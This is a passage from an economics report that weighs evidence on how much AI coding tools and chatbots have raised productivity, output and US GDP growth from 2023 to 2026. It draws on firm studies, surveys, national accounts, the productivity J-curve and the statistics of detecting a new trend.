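| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not measured | 30 |

The last column sums the unrounded effects, which gives the headline results of 180 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases. This sum assumes that people who adopted agents in 2025 had gained as much from autocomplete as people who adopted autocomplete in 2022.

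The 180 per cent figure also overstates the rise in total coding, because it averages each person's percentage change. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 60. The most active quarter of programmers make at least two-thirds of all commits, and their three effects add up to only 90 per cent. Weighting each quarter of programmers by its commits gives a total rise of about 100 per cent.

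Some of that rise may have little to do with AI, since people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and his co-authors looked at programmers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Those programmers made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Docker may also help people work faster, so 23 per cent is a rough upper limit on the increase that the timing of adoption could explain.

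The result for releases is the least certain, because the comparison leaves out programmers who had not published any before adopting AI, and they made up most of the sample. Users of Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, but the other two agents of the same type had no measurable effect.

*Who Is Using AI to Code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 GitHub developers, gives a much lower estimate. It uses software that recognises AI-written code, and finds that AI writes about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. It estimates that this has raised developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6 per cent. This estimate is probably lower partly because it covers developers in general, including people who hardly use AI, while Demirer and colleagues measure the effect on adopters.

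Demirer and his co-authors attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving at a stage and the human effort applied there, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy. But the estimate is only suggestive, because they fit a model with two unknowns to five results for autocomplete.

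The loss could also shrink. Agents that work alone raised the number of pull requests by 72 per cent, about twice their effect on commits, because they can submit pull requests themselves. If later tools can also test software and prepare releases, more of the gain should reach users.

### Checking the extra code

Code review limits how much of the extra code written with AI a company can safely use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company bought AI tools for everyone and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models.

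The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and co-workers merged most of them. That doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimate that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026.

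The effect could be smaller still. The same kind of comparison gives an average gain of 22 per cent over all the months after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and his co-authors think these methods understate the gain because they attribute the rapid rise in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI.

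The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If that pattern holds elsewhere, banks and government departments with decades-old software should gain less than this company did.

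The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up the difference mainly with automated checks:

| Share of pull requests | Before (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89 | 68 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 21 |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment therefore rose by only about 70 per cent. If the company had insisted on written comments for the same share of pull requests as before, reviewers would have had to write almost twice as many comments, or the company would have had to accept much less new code.

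So far the lighter checking has done no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes. Bug fixes rose faster than other work, but the data cannot show whether AI caused the bugs. Security faults and code that is hard to maintain may take years to appear. The study also has no figures for the company's sales, so the value of the additional code is unknown.

He and his co-authors found that the gain started at about 12 per cent and grew as developers used AI more. Demirer and his co-authors credit better models instead. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, the gain fell and levelled off after the initial excitement, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Learning alone would not produce that pattern. At the software company, however, the effects of experience and better models were impossible to tell apart. The cause matters for growth because better models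 can help existing users at once, whereas each new firm has to spend months learning.

### Finding users for the extra software

Demand can limit the gain even when a product gets finished. Demirer and his co-authors counted new products in four online software stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps in Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline, while the number of new products on SourceForge, the fourth store, changed little.

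The additional apps attracted hardly any extra use. In the three stores with usage data, total downloads or ratings in the first three months after launch stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so even a good new app may only draw use away from another.

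This result applies to consumer apps, which were already plentiful. It is weak evidence about software that companies write for their own use, such as a program that schedules deliveries, which can raise productivity even if nobody downloads it. But the result does show why economists cannot treat a rise in the number of products as an equal rise in GDP, since an app that earns nothing from sales or advertising adds almost nothing to measured output.

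### Hours and pay in Denmark

Programmers are unusual because AI can do so much of their work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 Danish occupations where chatbots should be useful, including marketing, teaching and IT support. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared changes among people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not.

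Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also found no effect among the heaviest users, at workplaces that had invested substantially in AI, or in occupations with flexible pay. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported that workers saved an average of 3 per cent of their time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

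These results are strong evidence against a rapid change in the labour market by the end of 2024. They are weaker evidence about productivity, because someone who saves an hour may do more work for the same pay. Any such gain would probably have been close to the 3 per cent of time saved, or smaller if people spent some of that time on breaks. The records also end before firms began to use agents widely.

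### Why better firms adopt first

Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would greatly exaggerate its benefits, because firms that were already doing well adopt it first. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms in Britain are more likely to use AI. Firms with older directors are less likely to use it.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, use survey and accounting data from 2019 to 2024 for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Output per worker was roughly 20 per cent higher at firms that used AI than at the others. After correcting for differences between the firms, the researchers estimate a much smaller effect from AI itself, a 4 per cent increase in labour productivity in the European Union.

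To make the correction, they match each European firm with American firms of the same size and industry that innovate, invest and borrow to a similar degree. They then use the share of those American firms that have adopted AI to predict the European firm's use of it. A company in Lyon may adopt AI because it has good managers, but those managers don't affect how many similar companies in Ohio adopt it.

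The method corrects for the advantage of a single well-run firm, but not for an advantage shared by a whole group of firms. If large, innovative manufacturers everywhere adopted AI early and were also becoming more productive for other reasons, the method would attribute some of those gains to AI. The survey also asks about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together, so many of these adopters were using older statistical software, not chatbots.

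Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4 per cent to capital deepening, because they found no job losses. The gain was concentrated in medium and large firms, and it was larger at firms that also spent on data, software or training. If capital deepening explains the whole gain, AI raised labour productivity at these firms without raising TFP.

AI can lower productivity at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and co-authors used Census Bureau data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Firms that adopted AI became less productive in the short run, and the loss looked larger after correcting for the tendency of better firms to adopt first. Firms that had adopted earlier went on to grow faster. This early loss followed by faster growth is the productivity J-curve at the level of individual firms. However, these firms mostly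 used AI for tasks like predicting when a machine would fail, and a chatbot should be much easier to install.

The main studies deal with selection in different ways, and each method leaves some room for error:

| Study | Comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Agents with the assistant and agents still waiting for it | One company and one kind of work |
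| METR, 2025 | Tasks assigned at random | Only 16 people, all experts on their own projects |
| He and colleagues | Each developer before and after adoption | Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI |
| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters and similar programmers a year earlier | People may adopt AI just before a busy period |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Changes among adopters and non-adopters | Pay and hours may not reflect output |
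| Aldasoro and colleagues | Firms whose American counterparts adopt more or less AI | Whole groups of firms may improve for other reasons |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' own estimates of AI's effect | Executives can't see how their firm would have done without AI |

### What executives report and expect

Yotzov and his co-authors surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from three central banks and an Australian university. They asked how AI had changed employment and sales per employee over the past three years, and what changes the executives expected over the next three.

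| | Four countries (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 69 | 78 |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity so far | 89 | 91 |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −0.7 | −1.2 |

The average effect on productivity so far is 0.29 per cent across the four countries, and the effect in the United States is no higher. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year, the same as Goldman Sachs's September 2026 estimate of AI's current contribution to US growth. The American executives' forecast works out to about 0.75 points a year, within the middle group's range of 0.5 to 1.5.

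The forecast deserves some weight because the researchers check who the respondents are, and executives' past forecasts of their own sales and staffing one year ahead were fairly accurate. But executives have no such record on AI, and this forecast covers three years. British executives' forecast also rose quickly, from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent in less than a year.

The averages also depend on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. Executives chose between broad categories, and the researchers counted any effect above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent. About 12 per cent of firms expect a productivity gain above 5 per cent. If those firms gained 15 per cent, the average forecast for the four countries would rise from 1.4 to 2.3 per cent. The averages could therefore understate the effect of a few firms with very large gains.

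The effects are small partly because most people still use AI for only a small part of the week. Executives use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and US employees in a related survey for about 1.8 hours. An employee with a 40-hour week would get 4.5 per cent more done if AI doubled their speed during those 1.8 hours, and about 1.4 per cent more if it raised their output in those hours by 30 per cent. Using AI for more of the week could therefore raise productivity considerably, even if AI stopped improving.

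### How many firms use AI

Estimates of adoption differ greatly. The table shows five, for the United States and for organisations generally. Yotzov and colleagues report the Census Bureau and McKinsey figures alongside their own.

| Source | Date | What counts as using AI | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | February 2024 | Use in producing goods or services | 5% of businesses |
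| Census Bureau | December 2025 | Use in any business function | 18% of businesses |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, US firms | 2019–2024 | Big data analytics or AI in part of the business | 34%, weighted by output |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | November 2025 | Any of several technologies, including text generation and robotics | 78% of firms |
| McKinsey | 2025 | Use in at least one business function | 88% of organisations |

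The Census Bureau broadened its question in late 2025, so the rise in reported AI use from 5 to 18 per cent exaggerates how fast AI spread. Among British firms that answered the same question twice, the share using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year, which is a better guide to the pace.

The Census figures are low partly because they count every business equally, whatever its size. In February 2024, firms that used AI made up 5 per cent of businesses but employed 9 per cent of workers. If that ratio were still the same, the 18 per cent of businesses that used AI in December 2025 would employ about 32 per cent of workers. The surveys of executives give higher figures because they cover a long list of technologies and count a firm even if it uses just one of them occasionally.

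Adoption and productivity gains also vary by industry. In Britain, adoption is highest in finance and in professional and scientific services. Across the European Union, computing and drug companies lead, and some food manufacturers are above average. Hotels and restaurants face greater obstacles because most are small and have little organised data. British information and communications firms report a productivity gain of 0.8 per cent so far and expect another 2.8 per cent in three years. Construction firms and restaurants expect much less.

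### From adopting firms to the whole economy

A simple sum turns the firm studies into an estimate for the economy:

gain in labour productivity = adopters' share of output × average gain at adopters

The two numbers have to use the same definition of adoption. In the executive survey, an average gain of 0.29 per cent across all firms means about 0.42 per cent at the 69 per cent that use AI. In the European study, firms gained 4 per cent, and the matching measure of US adoption is 34 per cent of output. Mixing the two surveys gives answers that are much too high or too low:

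| Adopters' share | Gain at adopters | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 69%, executive survey | 0.42%, same survey | 0.3% |
| 34%, European study's US figure | 4%, same study | 1.4% |
| 78%, executive survey | 4%, European study | 3.1%, too high |
| 18%, Census Bureau | 0.42%, executive survey | 0.1%, too low |

The first two rows give reasonable low and high estimates of the gain so far. The high estimate includes older kinds of AI and assumes that American firms benefited as much as European ones.

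Future growth depends on how much further adoption spreads and how much more each adopter gains. The next table starts from the European study's figures and covers the following ten years.

| Case | Adopters' share of output in ten years | Gain at adopters in ten years | Additional gain for the economy | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 4% | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 80% | 8% | 5.0% | 0.5 |
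| High | 90% | 15% | 12.1% | 1.1 |

The low case assumes that AI spreads but helps each firm no more than it did in the European study. The high case assumes that AI raises finished output by 30 per cent in half of each firm's work, about the same as its estimated effect on software releases. That is optimistic for most firms, because AI is better at programming than at most other work, but it is possible if the tools keep improving.

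The sum can be too high because some firms gain at the expense of their rivals. It can also be too low because it leaves out new companies, the AI industry's own output and faster research, which Acemoglu's formula also omits.

To raise US growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year for a decade, AI would have to make firms producing 90 per cent of output nearly 40 per cent more productive. The largest average gain in these studies of firms is 4 per cent, from data that end before most companies had tried AI agents.

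## What national and industry statistics show from 2023 to 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years. It grew by only about 2.2 per cent over the four quarters ending then, close to its old trend, because the other three quarters were much weaker.

AI can affect these figures through spending on data centres, which counts towards GDP straight away, and through higher output per hour from people who use it. Spending adds to growth only while it is rising, so the long-term forecasts depend mainly on output per hour.

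### How investment and imports enter GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other components, such as investment, already include them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by the remaining $25 million, which pays for the work of American builders and suppliers.

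News reports sometimes mention that imports are subtracted from GDP but omit that the same goods are also added. In *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*, Zahn wrote that AI had probably pushed down the first estimate of GDP because technology firms imported so many chips. But those chips are also added to GDP as investment, or as inventories if they are still in a warehouse.

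### The dispute over the first half of 2025

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of the year, although they made up about 4 per cent of GDP. Without them, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent.

The official breakdown gives a smaller share. According to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* (2025), this category added 7.55 percentage points to the growth of fixed investment in the first quarter and 4.51 in the second. Fixed investment is about 18 per cent of GDP, so the category added about 1.4 and 0.8 points to GDP growth, an average of 1.1. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, at the time put growth for the half-year at about 1.6 per cent, so the category accounted for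 about two-thirds of it.

Furman's figure may be higher because subtracting one inflation-adjusted total from another gives too much weight to products that have become cheaper, such as computers. The category's share of growth has also shrunk with later revisions. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives revised growth rates of 0.1 and 4 per cent for the two quarters, or about 2 per cent on average. If the category still contributed 1.1 points, it supplied a little over half of growth.

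Any such percentage is unreliable because companies rushed to import goods before tariffs began and then cut back. BEA (2025) calculated that imports subtracted 4.70 percentage points from growth in the first quarter and added 5.03 in the second.

The biggest problem with the 92 per cent figure is that it includes imported equipment. Over the whole of 2025, information-processing equipment contributed 0.37 percentage points to growth, up from 0.09 in 2024 and −0.07 in 2023, according to FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts the imported share at close to 90 per cent for computers and 80 per cent for communications equipment. If 85 per cent of all the equipment was imported, American equipment production added only about 0.06 points to growth.

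Software adds more to US output, because Americans write most of the software that US companies buy, but much of it has nothing to do with AI. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs concluded in early 2026 that AI investment had added roughly nothing to growth in 2025 after subtracting imports. The 92 per cent figure describes fairly well where spending rose, but it is a poor measure of how much AI added to US output.

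### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at 3.4 per cent, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3 per cent. The table shows the breakdown from Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026).

| Component | Contribution to growth (points, annual rate) |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.8 |
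| Fixed investment | 2.1 |
| Change in inventories | 1.6 |
| Government | 1.0 |
| Exports | −0.6 |
| Imports | −2.6 |
| Total | 4.3 |

AI accounts for much of the investment. In the first estimate, spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). This spending is roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP, so it added about 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth. A similar calculation for software gives about 0.5 points. Together, they contributed about a third of growth before subtracting imports.

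After subtracting imports, AI investment added little or nothing to US GDP growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth, while investment added 1.4 points.

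This comparison may slightly understate AI's contribution to growth because it leaves out inventories, which would include any equipment that companies had imported but not yet installed. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identifies inventories as the main reason growth picked up from the second quarter. Firms can't keep adding to inventories at that pace, which is a reason to expect slower growth later.

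Some of the workers and money in the AI boom would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so accounting cannot show what would have happened without it. Furman estimates this with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, and about 1 point of that was imported equipment. In the model, this extra spending, which began in mid-2024, makes GDP only 0.3 per cent larger, adding between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year to growth. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, doubles the gain to 0.6 per cent.

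Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, gets a much larger number, 1.3 points of growth over three quarters, but he does not subtract imports.

Part of the AI spending displaces other investment. Private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, according to Furman. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) points to builders who can't find workers and to computer prices, which used to fall but rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent.

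In Furman's model, if the spending boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. His estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI. He thinks these have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Revisions to the GDP figures

BEA's revisions are often as large as the acceleration forecasters hope to see. In March, BEA (2026) estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.7 per cent, and the figure is now 0.2 per cent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in one quarter at 1.5 per cent, which BEA has since revised to 2.2 per cent.

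A third of the upward revision to third-quarter growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, came from lower estimated inflation. The rest came from spending in current dollars, which grew by 0.6 points more than in the first estimate. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the higher investment figure mainly to revised software prices. If software was cheaper than statisticians first thought, the same spending bought more of it.

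BEA also measures the economy by adding up incomes, and that total grew by 4.4 per cent after inflation. The agreement between the two totals makes the dollar amounts more credible. It does not show whether the new software prices are right, because BEA adjusts both totals with the same price index. BEA's next estimate is due on 23 December.

Even with growth of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, the economy would have to grow at about 5.4 per cent in the fourth to meet the Council of Economic Advisers' forecast of 3.5 per cent for 2026.

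### Labour productivity since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the main series for output per hour, which covers nonfarm business.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6 |

The 3.6 per cent productivity growth reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is based on the first estimate of GDP. If the estimate of hours worked stays the same, the later GDP revision would raise that figure to nearly 5 per cent. It would also raise the yearly figure in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to about 2.4 per cent.

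Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the 12 years before, but those years were unusually weak. Average growth since 2019, at 2.2 per cent a year, is close to the 2.1 per cent average from 1953 to 2019. Growth over the latest year was about the same as the average since 2019, although AI became much more capable and many more firms used it. The series therefore shows a recovery from a weak period, with no sign yet of further acceleration.

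Output per hour can also rise because firms work their staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tries to remove this effect in a published estimate of TFP based on research by the economist John Fernald. The adjustment relies on changes in the length of the working week. If employees in an industry work longer hours than usual, they are probably also working harder, and their machines are probably idle less often. Suppose TFP grows by 1.5 per cent and firms use their workers and equipment 0.8 per cent more intensively. Adjusted TFP growth is then 0.7 per cent.

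The adjustment matters for a quarter like the third of 2026, when spending by households and private investors rose at a rate of 5.8 per cent after inflation. Firms that face a sudden rise in demand usually work their existing staff harder before they hire. Several years of faster growth in adjusted TFP would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity than one quarter of strong growth in output per hour, though the adjusted series is also volatile and subject to revision.

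### Industries that use more AI

Comparing industries can help to separate the effect of AI from anything that affects the whole economy. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares how much time American workers said AI saved them with each industry's productivity growth relative to its pre-pandemic trend. Growth had improved more, relative to trend, in industries where workers reported larger savings. The savings averaged about 1.6 per cent of all working hours, which the economists estimate could have raised US productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT's release.

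The relationship looks too strong for AI to explain all of it. For each additional percentage point of time saved, productivity was about 2.7 points further above trend, but someone who saves 1 per cent of their time can normally produce only about 1 per cent more. Something else, such as strong demand or earlier investment in software, probably helped the same industries. Workers also estimated the time savings themselves, and METR's trial found that programmers could be badly wrong about how much AI helped them.

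In early 2026, Goldman Sachs's economists found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. They did find median productivity gains of about 30 per cent at companies that measured AI's effect in customer support or software development. Both results can be true if most firms still use AI for a small part of their work.

The pick-up has come mainly from services. Information companies and professional services firms, both heavy users of AI, account for much of it. In manufacturing, output per hour rose at a rate of just 0.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. This pattern is only weak evidence that AI caused the pick-up because, as Arnon noted, productivity in the industries most exposed to AI was already growing faster. A convincing study would have to show that the gap in growth widened after 2022, and that it widened most where firms used AI most.

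### Other explanations for the pick-up

Output per hour has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019, so it is almost 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Executives estimate that AI raised their sales per employee by 0.3 per cent over three years, which would explain about a sixteenth of that gain. Even the higher estimate of 1.4 per cent, which comes from European firms and includes older kinds of AI, would explain less than a third. Some of the extra growth came before many firms used generative AI.

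The pandemic is a more likely cause of the early gains. Many people changed jobs in 2021 and 2022, often for better-paid ones where they may have produced more, and businesses bought software that let them operate with fewer staff. Remote work seems to have mattered less. Fernald and three colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared 43 industries in *Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth?* (2024) and found little connection between how easily people could work remotely and how fast productivity grew. Most of these pandemic changes raise productivity only once, so they don't explain well why growth was still above 2 per cent in 2026.

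The surge in new businesses could have a longer effect. Americans filed about 5.5 million applications to start a business in 2023, compared with about 3.5 million in 2019. Most of these businesses never hire anyone, but the successful ones take years to grow and win customers from less productive rivals. The surge began before ChatGPT was released, and some of the new firms are technology companies, so the surge could also explain part of the industry pattern.

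The business cycle probably explains some of the latest strength in productivity growth. Companies have hired cautiously while demand has grown, and Furman thinks output may be temporarily above what the economy can sustain. If so, productivity growth would slow once demand weakened or firms caught up on hiring.

Measurement error could make productivity growth look too fast or too slow. Growth looks too fast if statisticians underestimate software inflation or don't count all the hours people work. But these errors would have to get steadily worse to explain seven years of faster growth.

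No single explanation covers the whole period. Most plausibly, pandemic changes and new businesses were the main drivers of US productivity growth at first, and AI has recently added at most a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Productivity has grown much more slowly in Europe, where firms can buy the same AI tools. This suggests that factors specific to the United States matter more than access to those tools, although American firms may also have used AI better.

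### The productivity J-curve

AI's effect could be larger than the statistics show if the economy is still in the low part of a productivity J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts AI has to retrain staff, tidy its data and redesign its work. The wages it pays for this count as a cost, but the improved organisation does not count as output.

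Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. Afterwards they return to their old jobs, and the new methods make everyone 3 per cent more productive.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Goods produced ($ million) | Value of the redesign work ($ million) | Growth in measured output per worker (%) |
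|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 | +8.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 |

If statisticians counted the redesign at cost, output would stay at $10 million in years 2 and 3 and rise by 3 per cent in year 4. The official figures instead show a fall that did not happen, followed by a rise almost three times as large as the real gain.

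For a whole economy, the error in measured growth depends on how fast uncounted investment grows. If that investment rises by 0.5 per cent of GDP each year, measured growth is about half a percentage point too low. The error disappears once the investment levels off, and measured growth is too high if it falls. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that including the uncounted investment that went with computers and software would have made US TFP 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

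Brynjolfsson thinks the rise has started. In *The AI productivity take-off is finally visible* (*Financial Times*, February 2026), he put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent and argued that companies were beginning to benefit from earlier investments. Growth over the latest year was only 2.1 per cent. The slump that should have come first is also hard to find, since productivity has grown faster while firms were adopting AI than it did in 2007–2019. Uncounted investment may have been too small to have a noticeable effect, or other gains may have hidden its effect.

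The J-curve theory needs specific predictions, because its supporters can otherwise treat weak growth as the dip and strong growth as the recovery. It predicts that firms adopting AI spend heavily on training and reorganisation, at first fall behind similar firms in measured productivity, and overtake them a few years later. McElheran's study found this sequence among manufacturers that used older AI. The J-curve would be a poor explanation for AI's small measured effect so far if the firms and industries that reorganised most around AI in 2024–2026 had gained nothing on the others by the early 2030s. It would also fail if surveys found that firms had spent little on reorganisation.

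### How long it takes to detect a new trend

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a real change in trend can look like luck. The usual measure of uncertainty in an average is its standard error:

standard error = typical yearly variation ÷ √(number of years)

Economists normally want a change to be at least twice its standard error before they take it seriously. In a typical year, US productivity growth is 1 to 1.6 percentage points above or below its average, depending on the period. The table shows how many years of data are needed to detect a one-point rise in growth if the old trend is known exactly.

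| Typical yearly variation (points) | Years until one point equals two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 7 | 13 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 20 |

The waits in the last column are longer because, after the number of years in the middle column, chance variation would still hide a real one-point rise about half the time. The true wait is probably longer still, because booms and recessions last several years and neighbouring years are therefore not independent. Forecasters took several years to recognise the productivity boom that began in 1995.

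By the same test, the rise in growth from 1.5 per cent in 2007–2019 to 2.2 per cent since then proves little. With a typical variation of 1.3 points, the 0.7-point difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a difference of that size would often arise by chance.

A lasting rise in annual GDP growth from 2 to 5 per cent would probably be detectable within two years, and growth of 30 per cent would be obvious within months. Neither has begun. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in annual growth, roughly Acemoglu's estimate, would take more than 600 years of data to equal two standard errors, so only studies of firms and industries could confirm it.
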